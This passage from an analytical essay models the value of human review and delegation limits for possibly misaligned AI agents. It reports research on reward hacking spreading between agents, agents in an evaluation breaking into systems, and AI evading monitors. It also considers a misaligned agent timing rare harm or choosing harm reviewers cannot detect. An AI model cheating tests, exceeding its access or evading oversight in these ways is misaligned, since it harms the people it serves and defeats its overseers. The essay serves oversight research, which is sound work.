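| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.11% | 74% | 735 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.011% | 74% | 7,400 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.001% | 74% | 74,000 |

At the largest scale, the reviewers directly block almost none of the harm. But all copies of the agent share the same trained parameters, so catching one harmful act can expose a fault in all of them. If the firm then withdraws the agent, it prevents all the harm the agent would otherwise have gone on to do. At this scale, the reviewers are therefore valuable mainly for discovering faults.

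The last column of the table comes from a simple argument. Each harmful act reaches a reviewer with probability R/N, and the reviewer notices it with probability d. On average, the agent therefore commits

N / (R·d)

harmful acts up to and including the first one that somebody catches. The harm rate h cancels out, because an agent that does harm less often takes longer to catch but does less damage each day.

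A human role can be worth keeping because it exposes a misaligned agent sooner, even if the harm it blocks directly is worth less than the role costs. Suppose an agent handles refunds for many shops, and a harmful act costs $1,000. With the payment example's other figures, reviewing one decision blocks half a cent of expected harm and costs $3. Suppose also that customers' complaints would expose a misaligned agent after 30 days, and reviewers in less than a day on average. With p still at 5%, the next table shows the expected harm that earlier discovery prevents and the friction of 10,000 reviews a day for those 30 days.

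| Decisions a day, N | Expected harm prevented by discovery | Friction over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $15,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 million | $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| 10 million | $14.6 million | $900,000 |
| 100 million | $146 million | $900,000 |

The team is worth having above about 600,000 decisions a day. Scale matters here because the friction depends on R, while the harm that discovery prevents depends on N.

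The firm can also choose R. More reviews shorten the time to discovery, but each additional review shortens it by less. If the firm reviews for T days and each review costs $3, the sum of the expected harm before discovery and the friction is lowest at about

R = √(p·N·L / (3·d·T)).

For the refund agent, this gives about 6,400 reviews a day at 10 million decisions a day, and about 64,000 at a billion. The firm should therefore do ten times as many reviews when the agent makes a hundred times as many decisions.

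### When discovery comes too late

Harm before discovery still grows in proportion to N. At 100 million decisions a day, the refund agent would do about $74 million of harm before the first catch. That may be tolerable for refunds, which a firm can partly recover, but not for acts that endanger lives.

If a system does harm only once, discovering the act prevents no later harm. Reviewers would catch the act with probability d·R/N, which is 13.6% at 10,000 decisions a day and about 0.0014% at 100 million. At the larger scale, they would have only about a 1.4% chance of catching a system that stopped after 1,000 harmful acts. Random review is therefore poor protection against an agent that waits for one valuable opportunity.

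The formula for discovery also assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful act as a sign of misalignment when they catch one. They will catch many ordinary mistakes, and may mistake a harmful act for another of these. If the team treated only one in ten of the harmful acts it caught as a reason to suspect the agent, the average number of harmful acts before discovery would rise from 74,000 to 740,000 at the largest scale. Keeping a record of catches across all copies would help, because a pattern that looks accidental in one shop may look deliberate when it appears in fifty.

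Withdrawing the agent quickly matters more when its harmful acts are clustered in time. Suppose the agent behaves well on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day one decision in ten is harmful. The average harm rate is still 1 in 1,000, but on most days there is nothing to catch, so the average daily chance of a catch is about 1%, not 74%. On the bad day, reviewers would probably catch the agent within minutes. At 100 million decisions a day, each additional hour the firm took to withdraw it would allow over 400,000 harmful acts, compared with about 4,200 if the harmful acts were spread evenly across days.

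If an agent does harm only once in a million decisions, a team that reviews 10,000 decisions a day would need about 100 days on average to catch a harmful one, and the firm might have moved to a new version by then.

### How harm spreads between agents

Copies of a model share parameters, which is one reason many of them might do harm at the same time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. If each agent had decided independently and rarely did such things, it would have been almost impossible for so many to take part.

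Agents can also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

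In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' parameters had not changed, so an h measured on one agent at a time could be far too low for a team.

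The loss from a miss can therefore be much larger than L. At the rates Vaid found, about fourteen of fifteen teammates would cheat if they saw an accepted cheat, compared with fewer than one if they saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduces the spread but doesn't stop it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. At that rate, about five of the fifteen teammates would cheat.

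The cheat may spread despite the rejection because it shows other agents how to pass the test. A reviewer who refuses a harmful act should therefore also consider removing it from any record that other agents read. Warnings also reduced cheating when the record did not show that the cheat had been accepted. After one teammate cheated, 61 of 80 agents did the same. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to two after a second warning. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

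Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

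A fault becomes easier to find as it spreads, but by then more agents have it. Suppose a person reads the work of ten randomly chosen agents in a network of 256 and notices 13.6% of cheats. If one agent in the network cheats, the person has about a 0.5% chance of catching it. Once 30% of agents cheat, the chance of catching at least one is about 34%.

These experiments don't show that every swarm of agents will behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over unevenly to new problems. When the same agents moved on to a different problem, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had started with an empty record. But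 when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore limit the spread.

### When reviewers have too much to review

As N grows, a firm may try to keep up by sending more decisions to the same people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures of systems with many agents.

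*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates such overload using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. An AI model gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

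The best threshold for review is low enough that dangerous actions reach the reviewer, but high enough that the reviewer isn't worn out by safe actions and doesn't start approving dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
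| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results are not based on human data. Turan chose the fatigue curve, and the finding that more review can reduce safety follows from that choice. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, and in real work far fewer than two-thirds of actions are dangerous. The simulation shows that overload could make extra review harmful, but a firm would have to measure its own reviewers to learn at what workload that happens.

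In the simulation, extra review does harm only because safe actions use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones afterward would never let more dangerous actions through, since even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of them. A firm that reviews a sample of finished work can sort its queue this way. Sorting is harder when agents need approval before acting, because they are waiting for an answer and nobody knows what they will ask next.

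### Directing scarce review

Turan describes two earlier methods that take reviewers' limits into account when deciding which cases should go to a person. FALCON allows for reviewers becoming less accurate as their workload grows. DeCCaF divides cases among several people with limited capacity, and treats some mistakes as worse than others.

Suppose a misaligned agent makes 10 million decisions a day. In 100,000 of them, a harmful act would cost $100,000, and in the rest it would cost $100. The agent does harm once in 1,000 decisions of either kind. A team that reviewed 10,000 decisions a day at random would avert about $1,200 of harm a day. If it reviewed only high-stakes decisions, it would avert about $109,000.

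Reviewing a small random sample of low-stakes decisions is valuable even when a firm knows where the stakes are highest, because a misaligned agent might learn which decisions people review and do its harm elsewhere. The team that reviewed only high-stakes decisions would never catch an agent that did harm only in low-stakes ones. Suppose the team moved 1,000 of its 10,000 daily reviews to randomly selected low-stakes decisions. It would avert about $11,000 less harm a day from an agent that did harm everywhere, but it would have about a 13% chance each day of catching an agent that did harm only in low-stakes decisions, and about a 98% chance over 30 days.

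Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, address a related problem, in which a firm uses AI predictions for many tasks and can afford only some human answers to correct them. The firm wants accurate estimates for all its tasks, such as the average answer to each question in a survey. The number of human answers for each task should be proportional to

√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of an answer).

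Difficulty here means how much people's answers still vary after the firm has made the best use of the AI's prediction. A task nine times as difficult as another should get three times as many human answers. The firm doesn't know the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them from the answers it collects and requests the next answer on the task where it seems likely to help most.

On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. In synthetic tests, it used up to 22.7% fewer. The gain is small when tasks are similar and larger when their importance, difficulty and cost vary together.

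This method would suit a firm that wants to measure how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes in different kinds of work. It is less suited to finding hidden misalignment, because it would treat a kind of work in which nobody has yet caught harm as easy and send few reviews there, even if the agent was hiding harm in that work.

### Cheap automation and scarce expertise

The calculations so far have held R and d fixed while N grew. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that growth in AI could itself weaken human review. Their model compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second is

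cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience,

where the feedback delay is how long it takes for a mistake to reveal itself. Firms automate a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, and verify it only when verification fits their budget. Many tasks may therefore become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to verify.

In this model, if the expert is the same, verifying work whose mistakes take a year to appear costs 365 times as much as verifying work whose mistakes appear within a day. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating verification as responsibility for the outcome as well as time spent reading. This reasoning fits an auditor who must answer for a company's accounts better than it fits the payment engineer, whose review costs $2 whether a flaw would appear tomorrow or next year. For the engineer, a long delay mostly makes harm harder to recognise.

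Expertise also shrinks as AI takes over routine work, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience settles at

(hands-on work + simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades.

If automation halves the hands-on work and nobody adds simulated practice, the stock of experience eventually halves. At the same wage, verification then costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of experience the "Missing Junior Loop", because the junior jobs that once trained future experts disappear. Experts may also speed up the process, since their corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

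Hiring the most experienced people may not solve the problem. Suppose that doubling someone's experience halves the time they take to verify a task but multiplies their hourly wage by 2.8. Each verified task then costs 40% more.

The model measures the resulting harm as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work.

Suppose alignment is 95% and people can verify 10,000 tasks a day. The formula gives 500 units of misaligned, unverified work if AI does 20,000 tasks a day, and 9,500 if AI does 200,000. This work grows nineteenfold when scale grows tenfold because the verified share falls from 50% to 5%.

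Catalini and colleagues conclude that people will have to ration review and check samples. They also find that a firm that deploys more agents has more reason to pay for verification, because its total exposure is larger. In the refund example, too, review became worthwhile only at a large scale. But, as with the payment firm, this incentive weakens as more of the harm falls on others.

This theory was not fitted to data. Its pessimistic conclusion depends on how fast expertise fades and how well simulated practice can replace real work. Better tools could also offset the loss of expertise by exposing mistakes sooner. For the payment firm, the risk is that d falls slowly over several years, as engineers who once wrote such code retire and their replacements have only reviewed it.

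### A race between monitoring and evasion

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has modelled a setting in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building later AI systems. In the model, 5% of this AI labour is uncooperative at the start. Uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too.

Three processes then change that share. Cooperative systems accidentally produce some uncooperative successors. People and cooperative systems build monitoring, while uncooperative systems build ways to evade it, and AI development also becomes harder to follow as it grows. Finally, developers fix some of the problems they have observed. The share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is

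monitoring ÷ (monitoring + evasion and other blind spots).

Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises to about 25%. The group treats anything over 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Either about three times as much monitoring or fixing observed problems about six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. Even extremely fast fixes could not lower it below about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed.

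In EleutherAI's model, changing the human inputs alone did not bring the share below 10%. Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so the direct effect of human labour fades. The model relies on cooperative AI to do most of the monitoring, whereas Catalini and colleagues worry that AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check. People still affect the model's results by deciding how much to invest in monitoring and how quickly to fix problems.

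Observed misbehaviour is a useful but incomplete warning. Overall, 35% of the model's simulated futures ended well. The share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour caught up with human labour, and 29% among those where it was higher. But for every future that ended well, there was one that ended badly whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely, so a clean record never proved that a future was safe.

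The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all observed misbehaviour is the kind that makes later systems misbehave too. EleutherAI acknowledges that this assumption is crude. If only a tenth of the misbehaviour were of that kind, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model also assumes that developers never "fix" a sound system by mistake. Because it leaves out false alarms, it cannot show whether tripling the amount of monitoring would be worth the added friction.

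### Selection among AI systems

Lo and Zhao ask whether people's choices about which AI systems to keep could make later systems more helpful. They model competing lineages, such as families of models that share parameters and a training method. Each copy can put all its resources into making more copies or spend a fraction c of them on helping people, so helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times.

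Occasionally, a shared failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, and many need outside help to recover. If people restore mainly the copies that helped them, helping makes a copy more likely to recover. Selection can therefore favour helping even though no system plans ahead or cares about people.

Suppose people always identify helpful copies correctly and offer no other rewards. Let q be the chance of a shared failure in each generation. The share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is then

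q/c − (1 − q) × (a copy's ability to restore itself ÷ human help available per copy),

within the limits of zero and 100%. With q = 2% and c = 10%, the first part is 20%. If a copy's ability to restore itself is 1% of the human help available to it, the favoured share is about 19%.

If the total amount of human help stays the same, less is available per copy as the number of copies grows. With ten times as many copies, the favoured share falls to about 10%. With a little over twenty times as many, it reaches zero, even though no copy has become more capable and people judge as accurately as before. The loss becomes permanent if AI systems can keep multiplying without human help. If they can't, shared failures limit the population, and helpful behaviour may return.

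Poor human judgement has a similar effect. With the same q and c, and copies that cannot restore themselves, people would have to classify copies correctly more than about 86% of the time for selection to favour any helpful behaviour. Reviewers who noticed only 13.6% of harmful acts would fall far short. Harsher penalties might not compensate for this, because Lo and Zhao find that such penalties can favour systems that merely appear helpful or that evade control.

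The extra monitoring EleutherAI proposes would help here only if people used the results to decide which systems to keep. Lo and Zhao point out that selecting systems this way takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the more helpful systems that result. People who leave the checking to others then do better than those who check, so careful selection can disappear. Their model covers many generations of AI systems and uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't predict when this might happen. But a payment firm that withdraws a faulty agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because it bears the whole cost of switching while every other customer gains if the provider builds a better successor.

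## Handing over part of the decision

When people can examine only some of an AI system's decisions, they are delegating the rest, even if they didn't plan to. A firm can also choose which decisions to delegate. Suppose the payment agent makes 1,000 changes a day, of which 100 would each cost $10 million if harmful and the other 900 would each cost $100,000. Given the other figures in the payment example, the engineer adds the most value by reviewing only the 100 changes that could cost $10 million.

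| Changes the engineer reviews | Benefit a day | Friction a day | Net value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All 1,000 | $5,930 | $3,000 | $2,930 |
| The 100 high-stakes changes | $5,440 | $300 | $5,140 |

The break-even loss of about $551,000 is the dividing line between decisions the agent can make and those a human should keep. The firm has to enforce this line through the agent's permissions, because a misaligned agent could label a dangerous change as minor.

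Two formal models help people choose what to delegate. The first compares an agent's strengths with its misalignment, and the second limits how much a possibly hostile AI can influence.

### Delegating everything or one kind of decision

People routinely delegate to others who don't fully share their aims, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when this makes sense for AI. They consider three features of an agent:

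- Accuracy: how close its beliefs are to the truth.
- Alignment: how closely its aims match the principal's.
- Reach: which options it has, and so which decisions it will face.

A principal who would delegate every decision to an agent must have what is called total trust in that agent, even if they share the same aims. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal must come to expect at least that amount too.

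If the principal's and agent's aims may differ, the agent must be close to perfectly aligned to be safe to trust with every possible decision. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and values, and still preferred option A to option B while the agent preferred B. Someone could then construct a decision that offers a choice between A and B if the agent has those beliefs and values, and between two identical options otherwise. The principal can only lose by delegating this decision, because the choice matters only when the two disagree. An agent that is safe to trust with every possible decision must therefore agree with the principal about every such pair of options.

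A firm that delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate more disagreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, but the principal believes the agent is far too cautious and that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast.

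If the bet costs 50 cents, the principal expects to gain nothing by deciding alone. The agent would buy the bet only when its forecast is 60%, for an average gain of 25 cents. If the bet costs 90 cents, neither would buy it. Delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at any price, even though the principal and agent still disagree. If the principal knew that the forecast was 60%, they would pay 90 cents, but the agent would not. The principal could therefore do even better by asking for the forecast and keeping the decision.

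### An expert with a bias

Another of their examples shows the trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she should open it, because her expected payoff is (−5 + 3 + 8) ÷ 3 = 2.00.

Alice could instead let Bob decide. Bob first looks into a different box, which rules out one value for Alice's. But he is also biased, and values opening Alice's box at 4 more or 3 less than it is worth to her, with equal probability. The next table adds an unbiased Bob for comparison.

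| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Unbiased Bob | Bob with a bias of +4 | Bob with a bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Doesn't open |
| 8 | −1 | Doesn't open | Opens | Doesn't open |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

Delegating has an expected value of about 1.92, averaged over Bob's two possible biases, so Alice does slightly better by deciding alone. Bob's extra information would raise her expected payoff by 0.33 if he were unbiased, but his bias lowers it by 0.42. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion but find a much larger difference, largely because the score they give Bob leaves out two of the gains in their list of outcomes. The payoffs used here come from that list.

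A smaller bias might do no harm. If Bob's bias were less than 1 in either direction, he would make the same choices as an unbiased Bob, and Alice should delegate. For a particular kind of decision, misalignment matters only to the extent that it changes choices.

### How reach changes the verdict

An AI may have options that people lack, and it may enter situations they would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. In the example, suppose that 3% of the boxes Bob can reach are new ones that always contain 5. He opens these regardless of his bias, so the value of delegating rises from 1.92 to 2.01. Alice should now delegate, even though Bob is no better informed or aligned than before.

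Giving a delegate access to more options can also turn delegation from beneficial to harmful. In a separate example, Alice and Bob have the same aims and beliefs, and each is equally likely to face any of the boxes they can reach. Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one closed, so her expected payoff is 0.67. Bob can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so delegating to him raises the expected payoff to 1.90. But if he can also reach a sixth box that is worth −20 to Alice and gives him a private benefit, he opens it, and the expected payoff from delegating falls to −1.75. Delegating would be worse for Alice than deciding herself if the sixth box were worth anything below −5.5 to her.

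Alice would do best to lock the sixth box and let Bob use the first five. A firm does something similar when it lets an agent edit code but gives it no access to customers' money. Blocking one dangerous option is usually easier than making sure an agent would never choose it.

### Limiting what a hostile AI can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) starts from the harsher assumption that the AI either wants to help or wants to do as much harm as it can without being caught, and nobody knows which.

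In the main example, a treatment works for 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Each patient the treatment helps counts as +1, each patient it harms as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which is worth 0. A designer can also give the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats any group for which the AI reports that the treatment works at least half the time.

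At best, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The designer treats that group and gets +0.4. At worst, the groups are the same, but the AI falsely reports that the treatment works for nobody in the 40% group and for two-thirds of the 60% group. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the share of patients the designer already knows will benefit. The designer treats the 60% group, where nobody benefits, and gets −0.6.

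If the designer puts a weight w on the worst case, using the AI is worth

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w,

so full trust and no trust break even at a weight of 40%. But the designer has an option in between, which is to use an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. The AI can no longer get the larger group treated. That would require it to claim that the treatment works for half of more than 80% of patients, which is more than the 40% the designer knows to be true. It can influence only the small group, for about +0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

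| Design | Worst case | Best case | Best choice when the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: the attribute separates 40% of patients | −0.6 | +0.4 | below 1/3 |
| Hedge: the attribute separates just under 20% | −0.2 | +0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust: no attribute | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

By the same reasoning, the possible damage is more limited when the treatment works for fewer people. If it works for 25% of patients and the attribute singles out 1%, a hostile AI can cause at most 1% of the population to be treated wrongly. To get the other 99% treated, it would have to claim a success rate of at least 50% among them, which the designer would know to be false. A designer willing to risk mistreating 10% could single out one group of that size or several smaller groups that total 10%.

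The cap works even if no one notices a bad recommendation, but the designer must know the overall success rate. A payment firm rarely knows the equivalent rate for hidden flaws in its code, though it may know the rate for refunds. If the firm knows that about 2% of customers deserve a refund, an agent could not claim that 60% do.

### Limits on numbers and limits on information

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer fix what share of patients receive treatment, so the AI decides only which ones. If the designer sets the share at 40%, a hostile AI can no longer have 60% treated, and the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. Full trust then breaks even at a weight of 50%, and the hedge has no advantage.

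Tighter limits on the number treated reduce the possible benefit and the possible harm equally. Halving the number gives a benefit of +0.2 and a harm of −0.2, so the break-even point is still 50%. To improve the trade-off, the designer has to restrict what the AI knows.

For example, suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of patients, and the designer puts a weight of 62.5% on the worst case. With unrestricted information, treating 4/9 of patients is worth −1/9, so the designer should not use the AI. Now suppose the designer chooses medical data that might identify patients who are certain to benefit, but could never single out a group in which fewer than a third would. If the designer treats one patient in six, the best outcome is +1/6. At worst, a third of the treated patients still benefit, so the outcome is

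1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18.

The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, so this design would break even at a weight of 75%. The AI is therefore worth using at 62.5%.

The protection is strongest where the treatment works for about half of patients. No restriction can guarantee that a treated group does better than the average patient, so there is little protection in a group where the treatment works for only 10%. As designers become more cautious, the first groups in which they stop relying on the AI should be those where the usual decision is already clear. This rule assumes that wrong treatment does as much harm as correct treatment does good. If it does more harm, the relevant threshold moves away from one half.

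### Caps, shortlists and advice

A firm can also cap the size of an agent's actions, for example by limiting its spending or its access to tools. Suppose the right refund is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, an agent always wants to pay $25 too much, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The best cap is then $75. The agent overpays by $25 when the right refund is below $50 and pays $75 otherwise, which is the average right refund in those cases. If it wanted to overpay by $40, the best cap would be $60. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) likewise finds that more biased agents should have tighter caps. But a firm facing hidden misalignment doesn't know the bias, so it can't calculate the best cap. A cap on each refund also doesn't prevent thousands of small ones, so the firm would need a limit on the total as well.

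In another arrangement, the AI draws up a shortlist and a person chooses from it. The person can have less power than they appear to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. If an agent picks three suppliers out of fifty and leaves out the best, a manager can study all three carefully and find nothing wrong. Even with full power to refuse, the manager has almost no chance of noticing the harm.

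A person can keep more control by treating the AI as an adviser. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers an adviser that is truthful with a known probability and otherwise might say anything. It proves that the person should take moderate advice at face value and treat extreme advice as if it were less extreme. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the adviser knows which is right and has a 90% chance of being aligned. A misaligned adviser would do the most damage by always giving the wrong answer, so the person should treat the advice as 90% likely to be right, however confident it sounds.

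With two equally likely answers, the advice would be worthless if the chance of alignment were 50%. With ten, it would be useful if the chance were above 10%, because a misaligned adviser best hides the truth by spreading its lies over the nine wrong answers. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold is always between one divided by the number of possible answers and one half, depending on what the adviser knows.

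### How the models compare with the formula

The formula for V gives the value of a reviewer, assuming the firm would use the agent with or without one. The two delegation models include no reviewer and compare different amounts of power for the AI. They can help a firm decide what the agent may do, and the firm can then use V to decide which of those actions a person should check.

| | V | Herrmann and colleagues | Fudenberg and Liang |
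|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether to add a reviewer | Who makes the decision | How much the AI can influence |
| What is uncertain | Misalignment, harmful acts and whether a person notices | The agent's beliefs and aims, and the decisions it will face | The AI's aims, and what its information reveals about patients |
| What a misaligned AI does | Harm at an average rate h | Whatever suits its own aims | As much harm as it can without exposure |
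| Method | Expected value | Expected value | A weighted average of the best and worst cases |

In the formula, accuracy mostly affects B, the value of a sound decision, while reach affects both B and the stakes, L. Alignment affects p and h. A hostile AI of the kind in *Friend or Foe* would have an h close to 1, and d would be close to 0 because the AI would choose harm that reviewers cannot detect.

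Both delegation models mostly treat a single decision, so a principal cannot catch a bad act and withdraw the AI. Herrmann and colleagues sketch an extension in which the principal tries both arrangements and learns which works better, but they note that this suits low-stakes decisions, where mistakes do little harm. Testing an AI before delegating, as Chen and colleagues propose, would also provide evidence. Neither model gives the AI the option of waiting for approval, which it has in the off-switch game.

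Repeated decisions give a human more chances to catch a hostile AI, so an analysis that ignores repetition can overstate the danger. If every change the payment agent made were harmful, an engineer who noticed 13.6% of them would catch one after about seven changes on average. An agent that wanted to do the most harm over a year would probably behave well until it found an opportunity worth the risk of exposure. Repetition offers no protection against a single irreversible decision, because catching the agent afterward would not undo the harm.

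Both models also leave out human fatigue, although it matters less for a limit that works without anyone reading each case. Neither model covers many copies of one AI, which would all share any hostile aims.

### Whether worst cases deserve extra weight

Someone who maximises expected value weights the worst case by its probability. The argument for giving it more weight starts from how little anyone knows about that probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses situations, potentially including some that involve AI, in which people can imagine the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. It warns that the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is tempting in these situations but has serious problems.

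One problem is that maximin ignores evidence. In the treatment example, it would reject the AI whether the chance that it was hostile was 50% or one in a billion, and 400 of every 1,000 patients would go without a treatment that works for them. The rejection also depends on scoring an untreated patient as zero. If untreated patients might die, refusing the AI also has a terrible worst case.

A partial weight avoids the most extreme conclusions, but somebody has to choose it. In the 2025 treatment example, a weight of 30% leads to full trust and a weight of 60% to complete distrust, and no experiment can show which weight is right. A firm that has already raised L because a disaster would be irreversible also shouldn't add weight for the same reason, since that would count the same caution twice.

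A designer can easily set the weight on the worst case above the chance of misalignment by mistake, because the worst case in *Friend or Foe* combines a hostile AI with unfavourable facts about the patients. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang treat these two risks separately. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and an attribute singles out a group of that size. There is an 80% chance that everyone in the group needs treatment and a 20% chance that nobody does. A hostile AI can do harm only in the second case, since in the first it can do no worse than withhold a useful recommendation. It therefore causes an average loss of 0.05, while an aligned AI produces an average gain of 0.20. The designer should use the AI unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 80%. Assuming the worst about both the AI and the patients would lower that limit to 50%.

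*Delegation without Priors* (2026) uses another criterion, minimax regret, for a principal who knows which situations are possible but not how likely they are. Regret is the loss compared with the best action in the situation that arises. The principal chooses the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Giving the agent too much discretion can cause regret, but so can giving it too little, if that prevents it from adapting when adapting would have helped. Minimax regret therefore counts what people lose by refusing, which maximin tends to leave out.

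The best argument for pessimism is about how a misaligned AI would behave, not how likely it is to exist. Training doesn't search for the most harmful model it could produce, so it makes sense to estimate p from how often misalignment arises. But a capable system with hostile aims may look for the weakest point in its safeguards, so its average past behaviour is a poor guide. Dworczak and Smolin assign a probability to alignment but assume the worst about what a misaligned adviser says, because the person cannot rule out any message, even if active hostility is unlikely.

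For the payment firm, this means keeping p at 5% but setting h to 1 for any single change that a misaligned agent might be waiting for. If the engineer still noticed 13.6% of harmful changes and averted 80% of the harm from those, the smallest loss that justifies a review would fall from about $551,000 to about $540, so the firm should review nearly every such change. But an agent that chooses when to cause harm would probably also choose a change the engineer couldn't understand. Review would then prevent nothing, and the firm would have to rely on limiting the agent's access.
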